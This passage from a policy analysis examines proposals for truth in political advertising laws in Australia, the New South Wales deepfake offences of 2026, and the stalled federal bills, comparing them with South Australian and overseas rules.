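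Clear published reasons would reduce the first problem. A commission could state that it had dismissed a complaint because the claim was a prediction, and that it had made no finding on whether the claim was true. In *2024 ACT election* (2025), the Australia Institute thought the ACT's law seemed to be working well but wanted more information from the territory's commission. Party Y could still quote the reasons selectively, but reporters and opponents could correct it by citing the full document.

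Timing is harder to fix. A full court case takes much longer than a campaign, and even a ruling within days may come too late for people who have already voted. According to the Liberals, 29 per cent of electors voted at early voting centres in 2023, and the seat of Ryde was decided by 54 votes. The party cited Ryde to argue for faster action on breaches of the existing rules, but a late ruling on a false advertisement could also matter when many people vote early and the margin is that small.

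Fast rulings can also be wrong, and the Liberal submission gives an example. Before the 2023 election, the party asked the NSW Electoral Commission for guidance on a poster seeking second preferences from other parties' supporters. On election day, a local election manager in Wollondilly ruled the poster unlawful and stopped the party from displaying it. The candidate helpline would not connect the party with the enforcement team, and a staff member got through only by chance. The team then confirmed that the poster was lawful. The Liberals wanted a better way to reach the right officials, but their account also supports the case against hurried rulings. If an official can misjudge a fairly simple rule, mistakes about a disputed tax policy are more likely.

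Rann answered the worry about wrong rulings by pointing out that people can challenge them in court. This protects the law from lasting error, but it does less for a candidate who withdraws a true advertisement two days before the election, loses, and wins in court months later.

The possibility of a penalty may also make honest people say less. The committee that recommended repeal in 1984 expected publishers to seek legal advice before running political advertisements, leaving voters with less information. South Australia's defence for publishers reduces this risk. It does not protect authors, but Twomey notes that in a 1995 case the state's Supreme Court relied on a common law defence for honest and reasonable mistakes, so an author who checked the facts properly should be safe from conviction. Even so, the law could restrain small campaigners more than the powerful ones it is meant to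 restrain, because an independent candidate without a lawyer may drop an accurate criticism to avoid the trouble, while a large party can have its lawyers reword its own.

Choosing a penalty is also difficult. The threat of prison would deter a rich party more than a small fine does, but the person at risk would usually be the party official who authorises the advertisements rather than the leader who benefits from them. Twomey thought that parties might then struggle to find anyone willing to do that work. If courts could void elections over false advertising, judges would end up deciding who had won. Twomey also warned that the harsher the penalty, the more likely a court is to interpret the law narrowly or strike it down. Retractions, which Browne prefers to fines, are probably the best option, but they help only if they reach voters before they vote.

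### Who else could decide

The commission described four possible schemes to the committee and did not choose between them:

- parties and candidates take disputes straight to a court or tribunal, with no regulator
- they may go to a court or tribunal only after a regulator decides, from the complainant's material, that the case passes a threshold
- they complain to a regulator, which makes binding decisions
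- they agree among themselves to a voluntary scheme, with no legislation behind it

It later added that whoever decides must be, and must appear to be, "completely independent from the electoral process". That requirement excludes the commission but not the others proposed for the role.

A court would have the independence that the commission wants, and judges are used to weighing evidence about whether a statement is misleading. Twomey thought courts were better placed than electoral commissions for this reason. But judges may be reluctant to rule on political claims. In 1981 opponents challenged the election of three senators over advertisements that included a claim that Labor would introduce a wealth tax. The law at the time prohibited untrue statements likely to mislead electors "in or in relation to the casting of" their votes. The High Court held that this covered only the process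 of voting, not the choice of candidate. Parliament could prevent such a narrow reading with clearer wording, as South Australia has done.

Cost and speed are greater difficulties. A candidate with little money might never get to court, while a large party could bring case after case to take down an opponent's advertisements and drain the opponent's funds, a tactic Twomey called "lawfare". A court can issue a temporary order within days, but if the order lasts until the vote, it effectively settles the matter for that campaign. The 1984 committee had the same fear.

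Requiring a regulator to approve cases before they went to court would keep out the weakest ones. The regulator would have less to do than South Australia's commissioner, because it would rely on the complainant's material and would not have to decide whether the advertisement was false. But voters might take its approval to mean that the advertisement was false. A party could announce that an official had found a case against its opponent, and the opponent might have no chance to clear its name before election day. The extra step would also take time.

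The third scheme need not involve the commission. Browne had told the committee that Parliament could create a dedicated body, such as a panel of retired judges and experts in budgets or public policy. A panel would take the work and the blame away from the people who count the votes. Twomey objected that a permanent body would be inefficient, since most complaints would come in a short period every four years. A panel appointed only for each campaign would start with new staff and little experience, and could not act on advertisements that appeared earlier. Appointments would also cause arguments. If the government chose the members, its opponents would distrust them, and if both large parties had to agree, either could block the panel and the crossbench would have no say.

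Of the four options, only a voluntary code largely avoids the Liberals' objection of principle, because no official would force anyone to withdraw a statement. It would also be cheap, and the parties could adopt one before March 2027 without waiting for Parliament. But a party could refuse to join, and the campaigners most willing to mislead voters would have the least reason to sign. A party could also leave when it wanted to run a false advertisement. In either case, the scheme could do little more than criticise the party publicly.

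## The case for banning deepfakes alone: the New South Wales law of March 2026

By banning only deepfakes, the government avoided most of the dispute about who should judge political claims. Suppose someone publishes an AI-made video in which Chris Minns announces a death tax. The petitioners' law would require an official to decide whether Labor planned such a tax, while the deepfake ban requires the official to decide only whether AI made the video and whether Minns did what it shows. A voter who is convinced that Labor plans to introduce the tax can still agree that the video is fake.

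During Ireland's 2025 presidential election, a deepfake news report showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race and claimed that another candidate had won by default. Nobody had to assess a policy to know that the report was false. *Political deepfakes and the new laws in NSW* (Roth and Gotsis 2026), a paper for the state's Parliamentary Research Service, describes how Connolly complained to the platforms and to Ireland's Electoral Commission. Some platforms then removed the video, and she won the election.

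The government also wanted to leave ordinary campaigning alone. Jenny Aitchison, the minister in charge of the bill, told the Assembly that any such scheme had to be "carefully limited and proportionate" so that it did not suppress debate, satire, parody or legitimate opinion. She said the bill achieved this.

Some fakes are harder to identify than the Irish one. If someone publishes audio that sounds like a candidate insulting voters in a private phone call, the candidate may say it is fake and the publisher may say it is a leak. A prosecutor would then have to prove that AI made or altered it. Roth and Gotsis cite a British government report of March 2026 which found that detection technology was still in its early stages and that users lacked confidence in it. They also describe the "liar's dividend", the advantage dishonest politicians gain because voters who know about deepfakes may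 believe a false claim that a genuine recording is fake. Even so, a court is better placed to decide whether a recording is fake than whether a party secretly plans a tax, because witnesses and technical experts can give evidence about the recording.

### How Parliament passed the ban

Aitchison introduced the Electoral Legislation Amendment (Elections) Bill on 17 March 2026. The Assembly passed it on 25 March, and the Legislative Council passed it without amendment the next day. It became law on 7 April, and the deepfake provisions took effect immediately. The two AI offences were a small part of a long bill to prepare for the 2027 election. The bill also dealt with postal votes, party names and political donations, and raised the penalties for electoral material that breaks existing rules, as ministers had promised in April 2025.

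Aitchison said the AI offences would protect elections from misinformation that could "manipulate public opinion or unfairly target specific groups of voters". Her Labor colleague Nathan Hagarty was more concerned with how fast the technology had improved. He recalled in *Electoral Legislation Amendment (Elections) Bill 2026* (2026) that AI had recently struggled to draw a hand with five fingers, and called the realistic images it now produces "an emerging threat to the integrity of our electoral system". He also said people had used AI in other jurisdictions "to the detriment of voters", but gave no example.

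The Greens supported the bill. In the upper house, Cate Faehrmann called the AI provisions "absolutely warranted" and described them as a ban on AI-generated electoral material that is not labelled as AI-generated (Faehrmann, 2026, *Electoral Legislation Amendment (Elections) Bill 2026*). Her description covers only one of the two offences, because the other applies even to labelled material. Faehrmann sits on the electoral matters committee, so if she can confuse the two offences in a speech, campaign volunteers may well do the same.

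The Liberal member Alister Henskens, speaking for the opposition, argued that the offences would breach the implied freedom of political communication. He moved amendments to add a defence of substantial truth or fair comment, but the government did not support them.

### Section 189A: real people doing things they did not do

NSW Parliament's *Electoral Legislation Amendment (Elections) Bill 2026* (2026) contains the full wording of the main offence, section 189A of the state's *Electoral Act 2017*. During the election period, nobody may print, publish, distribute or publicly display "digitally generated electoral material" that shows a simulated person performing an act the real person did not perform.

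The offence covers all electoral material, not only advertisements, and applies to everyone. A voter who shares a deepfake of a candidate on social media could commit the offence, and so could a party that pays to broadcast one. Making a deepfake is not an offence under the section if nobody publishes it.

Material counts as digitally generated if AI generated its content "substantially" or altered it "significantly". The content must be video, images or audio, so a leaflet that AI wrote is not covered unless it also includes an AI-made picture. A misleading clip made with ordinary editing software is not covered either, even if it does as much damage as a deepfake. The section does not define "artificial intelligence" or "significantly". Sharpening a photograph with AI presumably doesn't count, but a court may have to decide how much alteration does.

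A simulated person is one that "purports to be a depiction of a particular real person", or that looks or sounds so much like a real person that a reasonable person would think it was probably them. The first test does not require the fake to be convincing, so a clumsy AI video with the premier's name under it might qualify.

The section does not specify whether speaking is an "act". It probably is, because the definition of "depiction" includes audio, and an audio deepfake usually contains only speech. The person depicted does not have to be a politician. Roth and Gotsis mention deepfakes from India's 2024 election in which Bollywood actors appeared to criticise the prime minister, Narendra Modi. The New South Wales law would cover a similar video of an Australian actor.

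The prosecution does not have to prove that the material misled anyone or that the publisher meant it to. This keeps the offence simple but also makes it broader than the government's description suggests. A realistic AI video of the state treasurer juggling banknotes appears to break the law even if every viewer understands that it is a joke. The section excludes "a cartoon or animated drawing" but has no general exemption for satire, so Aitchison's assurance is more reliable for cartoonists than for people who make realistic parodies.

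There may be many such parodies. Roth and Gotsis cite an analysis of 70 political deepfakes from the 2024 United States presidential election, which found that 78 per cent relied on things like humour and emotion rather than deception. The sample is small and foreign, but it suggests that a ban with no test of deception could cover more humorous or flattering deepfakes than deceptive ones.

Parliament could have written a narrower offence. Roth and Gotsis describe one that the legal scholar Ray proposed in the *UNSW Law Journal* in 2021. It would apply only if an altered image contained a materially inaccurate or misleading statement about electoral matters, and it would protect education, comedy and satire if the publisher identified the image as altered. This would be fairer to satirists, but it would require an official to decide whether a political message was misleading, which the government's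 approach avoids.

Ministers can exclude other kinds of material by regulation. Aitchison said the government did not intend to do so yet, but wanted the option because the technology was changing fast. The minister may not recommend a new exclusion between 1 October in the year before a general election and election day, or during a by-election. This stops a government from exempting its own advertisements during a campaign. It also means the government can no longer add an exemption for satire before March 2027.

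The law allows two defences, which the defendant has to prove. One is that the real person consented in writing. A candidate who speaks only English could therefore agree to an AI video in which she addresses voters in Arabic. Consent does not count if the person is under 17 or has a cognitive impairment, or if someone obtained it by duress or deception.

The other defence protects innocent publishers in much the same terms as the defence in South Australia's section 113. Most people who share a deepfake have no part in deciding its content, so their defence would depend on whether they should have known it broke the law. Someone who shared a deepfake after reading a news report that exposed it would struggle to rely on this defence.

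The maximum penalty for an individual is a $6,600 fine, six months in prison, or both. For a party or company it is a fine of $33,000.

### Section 189B: labels on invented people, events and places

A party can mislead voters with AI without depicting any real person. It could, for example, generate a video of an invented nurse weeping in an invented hospital corridor. Section 189B allows such material during the election period, but requires an AI label if a reasonable person would take the invented person, event or place for a real one.

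The label must state that the material is digitally generated electoral material. It must be written on an image, spoken in an audio recording, and both written and spoken in a video. Regulations may set further rules on how it appears. The section itself does not specify a size or duration, so a party might try to comply with small print and a rapid voice at the end.

The first version of the bill required a label on all digitally generated electoral material, according to the explanatory note published by NSW Parliament. An AI-made picture of a giant piggy bank would have needed one, although no voter would take it for a photograph. The Assembly limited the requirement to realistic material before passing the bill. The change spares campaigners from labelling obvious fantasy and may make the remaining labels more noticeable.

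Consent is not a defence to this offence. If a candidate agrees to appear in an AI-made video of himself rescuing a family from a flood, his written consent protects the publisher under section 189A, but the video still needs a label because the rescue is invented. Publishing a deepfake of an opponent without consent breaks section 189A even if a label clearly identifies it as AI.

The innocent-publisher defence applies here too. The maximum fines are lower, at $2,200 for an individual and $11,000 for an organisation, but an individual can still go to prison for up to six months.

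Neither section deals with whether the message is true. If the invented nurse falsely says that the government plans to close her hospital, the party can still comply with section 189B by adding the label.

### How many days the ban will cover

Both offences apply only from the issue of the writ until 6 pm on election day. The NSW Government moved the election from 27 March to 13 March 2027 to avoid the Easter weekend, but no official date for the writ appears to be available yet.

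The 2023 election is a good guide to how long the ban will last. IndyNR's *There's an election in the wind* reports that nominations opened on Monday 27 February that year. The NSW Government Gazette's *Writs of Elections* (2023) dates the writs to 6 March, a week later and 19 days before the vote. Under the 2026 Act, nominations for the coming election open on Monday 15 February 2027. If the writ again follows a week later, on 22 February, the ban will cover 20 calendar days, including election day. An earlier writ would make it longer.

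On the likely timetable, the deepfake ban will cover only the last eighth of the period in which campaign spending is capped. The same Act starts that cap on 1 October 2026, so it will apply for 164 days.

Before the writ is issued, a party may publish a deepfake of an opponent without breaking either section, and may show an invented nurse without an AI label. Other laws still apply. Creating or distributing a sexually explicit deepfake is a crime in New South Wales at any time, and the victim of another kind of deepfake may be able to sue for defamation, though Roth and Gotsis note that suing takes time and money.

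A short ban is defensible because a candidate has the least time to answer a fake in the final days of a campaign, and a three-week ban restricts political speech less than a year-round one. But a voter who sees a convincing fake in January may still remember it in March. The start date is also predictable, so a campaigner could publish a deepfake the weekend before the ban begins and let it spread.

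That campaigner could still break the law once the writ was issued, because the offences cover distributing and publicly displaying material as well as publishing it. A party that left an old deepfake on its website would probably be committing an offence from that day, and people who went on sharing copies could be too.

The ban also ends before the count. A deepfake in which an election official appears to admit to destroying ballot papers would be lawful under section 189A if someone first published it at 7 pm on election night. Roth and Gotsis report that a Senate committee on AI warned in 2024 about post-election deepfakes intended to undermine confidence in the result.

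### Who can act against a deepfake

The NSW Electoral Commission enforces the *Electoral Act*, so complaints about deepfakes would go to it. The 2026 Act also bars anyone from starting a prosecution for any offence under the *Electoral Act* without the commission's consent. This prevents parties from using private prosecutions to harass each other during a campaign, but it leaves a candidate with little recourse under the Act if the commission decides not to proceed.

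The law's most serious practical weakness is that neither new section lets the commission, a court or anyone else order the removal of a deepfake. A prosecution would almost certainly finish after the election, so the penalties can deter people from publishing a fake but cannot stop one that is already spreading. The federal eSafety Commissioner can order the removal of some online material, such as serious abuse or sexually explicit images shared without consent. Roth and Gotsis explain that for most other political deepfakes, the platform decides whether to remove them.

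The commission has some other ways to respond. It already asks platforms to remove posts that break the rules on electoral material, and deepfakes now break them. The 2026 Act also lets it disclose more about its enforcement work when it considers this in the public interest, so it might be able to warn voters about a particular video. Printed material is easier to control. Campaigners must register what they hand out on election day, and the Act extends this requirement to material distributed within 100 metres of an early voting centre. The commission therefore sees those leaflets before voters do, but it doesn't see TikTok videos in advance.

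Platforms have no new duty to detect, label or remove deepfakes. A platform might commit an offence by distributing one, but it could usually rely on the innocent-publisher defence. That defence would be weaker once the commission had told the platform about a particular fake, which gives platforms some reason to cooperate.

Otherwise the system depends on voluntary promises. An Australian industry code on misinformation is not legally binding. Meta pledged to remove deepfakes during the 2025 federal election, according to Biometric Update's *NSW criminalizes political deepfakes ahead of 2027 elections*. Google, Meta, Microsoft and other technology companies made similar promises in a 2024 international accord on elections. The Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, reviewed the accord a year later and found that companies had followed through inconsistently,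 with too little independent verification to judge their progress.

The offences will work best against people the commission can identify. Electoral material must carry the name and address of the person who authorised it, and parties generally have a reputation and money to lose. People who run anonymous accounts abroad have no reputation or money at stake, and a six-month prison term in New South Wales is unlikely to deter them. Roth and Gotsis cite an ABC News investigation of March 2026 into foreign Facebook accounts that used an AI version of Pauline Hanson, the leader of the One Nation party, to manipulate Australians.

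The NSW Electoral Commission does not appear to have published guidance on either new offence. Its general guide, *Preparing your electoral material*, predates the 2026 Act. In it, the commission says that it does not give legal advice on whether material complies with the law and suggests that campaigners seek their own. A large party can do that easily, but an independent candidate may have to guess whether an AI-made parody counts as an "animated drawing".

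### The South Australian model

The government told Parliament that South Australia had introduced similar offences, and the main ban follows that state's law closely. Section 115B of South Australia's *Electoral Act 1985* makes it an offence to distribute an "artificially generated electoral advertisement" in which a simulated person does something the real person never did. The two laws also have similar defences.

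The New South Wales ban is wider than South Australia's in one important respect, because it covers any electoral material rather than only advertisements. South Australia's rules might miss a video like the Peter Dutton deepfake on RedNote, but it could easily count as electoral material in New South Wales because it could influence a vote.

New South Wales also has heavier penalties. The maximum fines under section 115B are $5,000 for an individual and $10,000 for a corporation, with no prison term. A party that breaks the New South Wales ban could pay more than three times as much.

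South Australia's law is stronger in other ways. Its ban appears to apply all year, and its label rule covers AI-generated advertisements in general, as the first version of the New South Wales bill did. The state's Electoral Commissioner can also seek a deepfake's withdrawal, through the Supreme Court if necessary. In a short campaign, that power may help the victim more than a larger fine months later.

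The New South Wales and South Australian governments describe deepfakes in similar terms. The South Australian Attorney-General's Department's *Robocalls, AI ads banned under electoral reforms* defines them as "extremely realistic but false" depictions of real people. But South Australia also has section 113, so a party there cannot avoid the law by putting a deepfake's false claim in a leaflet instead, as it could in New South Wales.

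### Bans and labelling duties abroad

Other countries have mostly either banned political deepfakes or required labels on them. In the United States, 26 states had laws on political deepfakes by December 2025. Minnesota and Texas banned them for a set number of days before an election, while the other 24 required a disclosure. New South Wales does both, banning deepfakes of real people and requiring labels on deepfakes of invented people.

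Some foreign bans are narrower but easier to enforce quickly. In the Canadian province of Manitoba, the offence applies only to someone who knowingly distributes a deepfake and intends to affect an election or undermine confidence in it, so a careless voter or an obvious satirist is at less risk than in New South Wales. Manitoba's Commissioner of Elections can also issue a stop notice, and anyone who ignores it can be fined up to $20,000 a day. Singapore's ban gives officials even more power. The official in charge of an election can direct a social media company to remove a deepfake advertisement, and a company that doesn't comply can be fined up to $1 million. South Korea also has a ban.

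The European Union relies more on disclosure. Its AI Act requires people and organisations that use AI to make a deepfake to disclose this, unless the use is personal and non-professional. Section 189B has no such exception, so a New South Wales voter who posts a realistic AI image of an invented riot to influence the election must label it, just as a party must. A separate EU law requires the largest platforms to reduce risks to elections, for example by marking deepfakes prominently. New South Wales places no comparable duty on platforms.

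## The case for a national law, and why none has passed

During the 2019 federal election, the Coalition ran a campaign claiming that Labor would introduce a death tax, although Labor had no such policy. The claim spread through social media, radio advertisements and automated phone calls, and Labor had no legal way to force a correction, according to The Daily Aus' *The push to make it illegal to lie in political ads* (2026). South Australia's law did not protect voters there because it covers only state and local elections.

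Even if every state copied South Australia's law, parties could make misleading claims in federal campaigns. Lying in a political advertisement was still legal at the 2025 federal election, as Browne (2025) pointed out when three crossbenchers introduced a bill to change this.

### What Canberra could do that a state cannot

Radio networks and social media cross state borders, so an advertisement in a national campaign could face different rules in each place people see it. The large platforms also already deal with federal bodies. The federal parliamentary committee's report describes a written agreement that the Australian Electoral Commission (AEC), which runs federal elections, made with Meta, Twitter, Google, Microsoft and TikTok before the 2022 election. The agreement set out how the AEC would refer harmful election content to the platforms for removal. It applied only to content that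 broke the law or a platform's own rules, so a wider law would have given the AEC more to refer.

Material from abroad strengthens the case for a national law. In June 2026 the Greens senator Sarah Hanson-Young told the Senate about deepfakes of the journalist Natalie Barr clashing with politicians. She said operators in Vietnam ran most of the accounts posting them, and that in one post the fake Barr questioned whether Hanson-Young was Australian (Senate transcript, OpenAustralia 2026). Neither the New South Wales government nor the federal government can easily fine someone in Vietnam, but a federal regulator with power over platforms could have the posts taken down.

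Most of the federal proposals, however, would change the law on federal elections and referendums, so they would not apply to the New South Wales election in March 2027. Millner's petitioners would still need a state law.

### The ban of 1983 and the committee's advice forty years later

The federal parliament first banned misleading political advertising in 1983, during a large overhaul of electoral law. The *Commonwealth Electoral Legislation Amendment Act 1983* (Federal Register of Legislation, 1983) also created the AEC. Parliament repealed the ban in 1984, after a committee advised that it was too broad to work. Crikey attributes the repeal to both major parties turning against the ban once they realised what it meant. Both accounts could be true, since a ban that broad would have covered much of what the parties published.

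Federal law still prohibits material likely to mislead voters "in relation to the casting of a vote" and requires political advertisements to name the person who authorised them. During the 2022 election the AEC investigated 826 communications and found that 180 broke the law, mostly by breaching the authorisation rules. Many people complained about misleading content, and the AEC told the federal committee that these complainants were frustrated by how little it could do.

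In its report on that election, the committee recommended that the government develop a truth in political advertising law, using South Australia's as a guide. Labor and the Greens had supported one in their submissions. The Liberals said Labor had no mandate for it, and the Nationals said they could not support a law without seeing the details. But the party's New South Wales branch told the committee it could perhaps support a change if the model was "palatable".

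The committee had more trouble finding a body to judge advertisements. The AEC did not want the job and suggested the Australian Communications and Media Authority, the broadcasting regulator. The authority already rules on the accuracy of broadcasts, but told the committee that such judgements were "hard to do quickly". Some witnesses suggested the consumer regulator, which said the work would draw it into politics and make it less effective. The committee still recommended giving the job to a separate division within the AEC. It relied on the experience of South Australia's electoral commission, but admitted that the state worked on a much smaller scale.

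The law professor Joo-Cheong Tham proposed regulating how parties check their advertisements, so that the AEC would not have to judge disputed claims, such as those about tax policy, during a campaign. A senior party official would sign off each advertisement after following a set procedure for checking its claims. The AEC would then check whether the party had followed the procedure, and a party that had skipped it could lose some of its public funding. A party could follow every step and still publish something false, but careless errors would be less common.

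### The government's bill of November 2024

By September 2024 the federal Labor government had committed to introducing a law before the 2025 election, according to the Susan McKinnon Foundation's *Truth in Political Advertising Interim Report 4* (2024). The government introduced a bill on 18 November. The bill would apply South Australia's test to electoral and referendum material, and expressly includes deepfakes, according to the summary in the Parliament of Australia's *Electoral Legislation Amendment (Electoral Communications) Bill 2024* (2024).

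Unlike the offence that New South Wales adopted in 2026, the federal bill would have made a deepfake unlawful only if it was inaccurate and materially misleading. The bill also exempted satire, opinion, art, education, professional news and private communications. A realistic video of a treasurer juggling banknotes would probably have been legal under the federal bill, but New South Wales appears to ban it during an election period.

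Anyone authorising material substantially created or modified by digital technology would also have had to disclose this in the material, even if it deceived nobody. The ban would have applied only to advertisements and promotional material, such as pamphlets and posters, that already had to name an authoriser, so it would have been little use against anonymous accounts.

*Govt's election deepfake ban to 'languish' until 2026* (Brookes, 2024) describes how the government proposed to deal with the AEC's reluctance. A retired Federal Court judge would lead a panel of 15 people within the AEC but independent of it. The panel would make an initial decision within two days and could ask the authoriser to change or remove the material. If the authoriser refused, the panel would have to go to the Federal Court, which could impose a penalty of up to $330,000. That is more than 13 times South Australia's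 maximum, so a party would find it harder to treat as a campaign expense.

Two days is fast for a body that has to hear both sides, but it may still have been too slow. The same bill would have ended the ban on broadcasting election advertisements in the last three days before a vote. A party could have aired a false claim on television on Thursday and not received the panel's first decision until Saturday, when people were already voting.

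Even if Parliament had passed the bill at once, only the labelling rule could have been in place for the 2025 election, because the ban on misleading material would not have started until 2026. The House of Representatives never debated the bill after the government introduced it, and it lapsed on 28 March 2025, when the house was dissolved for the election.

### The explanations for dropping it

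Labor has given more than one reason for not passing a national law. Around the time of the 2025 election, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he would like to have "another crack" at the issue. He said Labor had tried to pass a range of legislation "which we didn't have support for from the Coalition". The Australia Institute, which reported the exchange, replied that Labor could have passed the bill with the minor parties and independents. It also noted that Peter Dutton, then opposition leader, had called such laws "probably welcome".

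Albanese's explanation is incomplete at best. The government never put the bill to a vote, so the Coalition never voted against it. Albanese could more reasonably have argued that a government should not change election rules without its main opponent's agreement, since the next government might repeal the changes. But that would mean the government chose to wait for the Coalition, whereas he presented the Coalition as having blocked the bill.

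Labor did win the Coalition's support for another electoral bill, introduced on the same day in November 2024, which limited political donations and campaign spending. *Federal Electoral Reform Bill passed by The Labor-Liberal Alliance* (Pittwater Online News, 2025) reports that the Liberals agreed after the government made concessions, including raising the proposed cap on individual donations from $20,000 to $50,000. The bill passed both houses on 13 February 2025, less than three months after its introduction.

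Zali Steggall, the crossbencher who represents the Sydney seat of Warringah, predicted on the day the government introduced both bills that it would leave the advertising bill to "languish" because it did not want to be stopped from lying. Fellow crossbencher Zoe Daniel later complained in a statement distributed by Medianet that truth in advertising was still "parked" while the major parties secured more public funding for themselves. Steggall's claim about motive is hard to prove, and both women had another grievance, since they thought the spending limits favoured large parties over independents. But the timetable shows that Labor cared more about the donations bill.

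Shortly before the election, the government formally responded to the federal committee, agreeing that a truth in political advertising law would ensure voters "can trust the information they receive during elections". AAP's *Political truth laws get tick, AI threat to poll pruned* quotes independent senator David Pocock, who called it "the height of hypocrisy" to endorse the recommendation after failing to act on it.

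AAP's *Deepfakes and campaign disinformation in crosshairs* (June 2026) gives a different reason. It reports that the government abandoned its bill after citing the AEC's fear that disputes with parties over advertising would damage its reputation for impartiality. The concern was real, but the AEC had raised it in 2022, two years before the government wrote the bill, and ministers had designed the separate panel to address it. If they later decided that a panel inside the AEC was still too close, they could have moved it elsewhere.

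Public opposition is unlikely to be the reason no national law has passed. The Australia Institute's April 2025 poll found that at least 79 per cent of voters in every group it reported supported a truth in political advertising law, including 88 per cent of Coalition voters and 92 per cent of One Nation voters. A June 2026 poll for the Australian Democracy Network found lower overall support, at 70 per cent, but the law was still the most popular of the six reforms in the poll.

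### The private bills since the 2025 election

In July 2025 Steggall, Pocock and Kate Chaney, an independent from Western Australia, brought the Labor government's own 2024 bill back to Parliament. Pocock introduced the Senate version, and the summary in the Parliament of Australia's *Electoral Legislation Amendment (Electoral Communications) Bill 2025 (No. 2)* (2025) matches the 2024 summary word for word.

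Pocock's second bill, known as My Face, My Rights, instead concerns a person's control over their own face and voice, so it would apply outside politics and all year. Steggall's bill of June 2026 again covers advertising, and would have a new body judge it.

| Bill | Who would decide | Maximum penalty | AI label | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pocock's electoral communications bill, July 2025 | A panel inside the AEC, with enforcement by the Federal Court | $330,000 in the government bill it copies | Required | Before the Senate in November 2025, with no debate listed after its introduction |
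| Pocock's My Face, My Rights bill, November 2025 | The eSafety Commissioner for removals, and courts when victims sue | 500 penalty units, plus any damages | None | Debated in the Senate in June 2026, with Labor opposed |
| Steggall's truth in political advertising bill, June 2026 | An independent standards board | $300,000 | Required | Introduced in the House of Representatives, where it needs Labor's support |

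Steggall has been trying to pass a national law since 2021, and her successive bills have changed who would judge complaints. Her first, described in the Parliament of Australia's *Commonwealth Electoral Amendment (Stop the Lies) Bill 2021* (2021), gave them to the Electoral Commissioner, who could order a retraction or an apology. The version copied from the government used a panel within the AEC. Her 2026 bill would create an Independent Political Advertising Standards Board, which she told AAP was a response to "the government's excuses". The board could order corrections, retractions or removal, and would apply a code requiring advertisements to be accurate and supported by evidence.

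Requiring evidence would help with accusations that are hard to disprove, such as claims of a secret plan for a tax. Steggall says campaigners could still call the prime minister a liar as an opinion, and that the bill is not meant to stop satire or robust debate (George, 2026, *'Without these laws, our democracy is broken'*). Much would depend on how the board applied the code and who appointed its members.

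The My Face, My Rights bill would fill two gaps in the New South Wales deepfake ban, though it would not stop false leaflets. Digital Policy Alert's *Online safety and other legislation amendment (My face, My rights) Bill 2025* (2025) explains that the bill covers realistic generated or altered material that falsely depicts an Australian's face or voice. The eSafety Commissioner could order platforms, hosting companies and individual users to remove it if the person depicted had not consented. A candidate in the 2027 state election could therefore have a deepfake taken down in January, before the state ban begins. The victim could also sue anyone who knowingly or recklessly used the fake to cause harm or make money, without proving financial loss.

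In the Senate debate on 25 June 2026, Labor said it shared Pocock's aims but would vote against his bill. Senator Murray Watt objected to "piecemeal" reform and to overlap between the eSafety Commissioner, the privacy regulator and the police. He said the government preferred a digital duty of care, a general obligation on online services to prevent harm. He also said the right to sue for serious invasions of privacy, which Parliament created in 2024, "may" cover deepfakes.

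That right would be a poor fit for many political deepfakes. A fake video of a premier announcing a tax reveals nothing private about her, even if it harms her. The concern about overlap is stronger, but it could be a reason to amend the bill, and Pocock had offered to discuss amendments. Labor did not say when it would introduce its duty of care or whether the duty would cover a deepfake of a politician.

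The Greens supported Pocock's bill, but Pauline Hanson opposed it because it has no exemption for satire. She feared it would cover One Nation's *Please Explain* cartoons, which depict many federal politicians. The bill covers only realistic material, so it probably would not apply to an ordinary cartoon. Her objection is stronger for lifelike AI satire, which could be realistic enough to be covered even if viewers understood the joke. The bill exempts journalists working under professional standards, but that exemption would not protect a comedian or a party.

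### What the AEC thinks it can and should do

Jeff Pope, the Australian Electoral Commissioner, told a parliamentary committee on AI on 14 October 2026 that the technology was a new threat that "amplifies and accelerates existing threats to electoral integrity", as The Queenslander's *‘Biting heads off puppies’* (2026) reports. He had sounded less worried in early 2025, when he said AI had not had "a huge impact" on the many elections held around the world the year before.

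Chaney asked Pope what he could do about a deepfake of the prime minister biting the head off a puppy. Pope said the AEC had no power to contain it, and the same was true of a fake showing the prime minister handing a bag of cash to "someone dodgy". The AEC could act if a deepfake of a senior politician told people to fill in the ballot paper in a way that would spoil their votes. The distinction comes from the rule on the casting of a vote, which does not depend on how much harm a fake does. The fake showing the bag of cash could easily change more votes than the one giving false voting instructions.

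The AEC can also act against campaign material that lacks proper authorisation, educate voters and publish general corrections of false claims. Pope said the AEC could only very rarely rule on whether something was true, and that the more it had to regulate and judge, the more people might challenge its impartiality. He raised the possibility of a legal requirement to label deepfakes. This fits his other answers, because enforcing a label would not require the AEC to rule on the message. He warned that a complete ban on deepfakes might breach the implied freedom of political communication.

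Pope's evidence gives Steggall a reason to want a separate board and the government a reason not to give the job to the AEC, but it doesn't justify inaction by either of them.

### How far the charge of inaction holds

Browne's article, published on the morning of the New South Wales debate, had a headline about the nation losing its way on AI-generated deepfakes. Federal law does already cover some deepfakes. Sharing a sexually explicit one without consent is a crime with a maximum sentence of six years in prison, or seven if the offender also made it, according to the Attorney-General's Department.

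The government also proposed a separate bill in 2024 that would have given the broadcasting regulator new powers over how platforms handled seriously harmful misinformation. The government dropped it, and the Minister for Communications blamed the Coalition for putting partisanship first in *Communications Legislation Amendment (Combatting Misinformation and Disinformation) Bill 2024* (2024). Albanese may have had this bill partly in mind when he complained about a lack of Coalition support.

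The charge is much fairer on political advertising. Crossbenchers have kept introducing bills, and the government wrote a detailed one too, so federal politicians have draft laws to work from. The Parliament of Australia's *Electoral Legislation Amendment (Fair and Transparent Elections) Bill 2024 (No. 2)* (2024) records that one crossbench bill, which included a ban on misleading electoral material, got as far as a Senate debate on 4 July 2024 before it lapsed. But Parliament has not passed a ban on false statements of policy or fact since the 1984 repeal, and federal law still has no general ban on political deepfakes.

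Labor has a majority in the House of Representatives, so none of the private bills can pass without its support. When Steggall raised her bill in Question Time in June 2026, Albanese called the issue of political advertising "very real" and said AI should concern the whole Parliament. He does not appear to have promised to support her bill or to introduce another. The 2024 bill allowed more than a year between its introduction and the start of its main ban. On a similar timetable, Labor would need to introduce a new bill in early 2027 for the ban to start before the next federal election, which is due by May 2028.

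## What the record in South Australia and the ACT shows

Browne argued in The New Daily in September 2026 that truth in political advertising laws must be viable because South Australia's has operated for 40 years. But a law can last that long simply because parties find it harmless. More useful tests are whether officials have separated false statements of fact from opinions, whether they did so before people voted, and whether parties and voters still trusted them afterwards.

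### What the commissions counted

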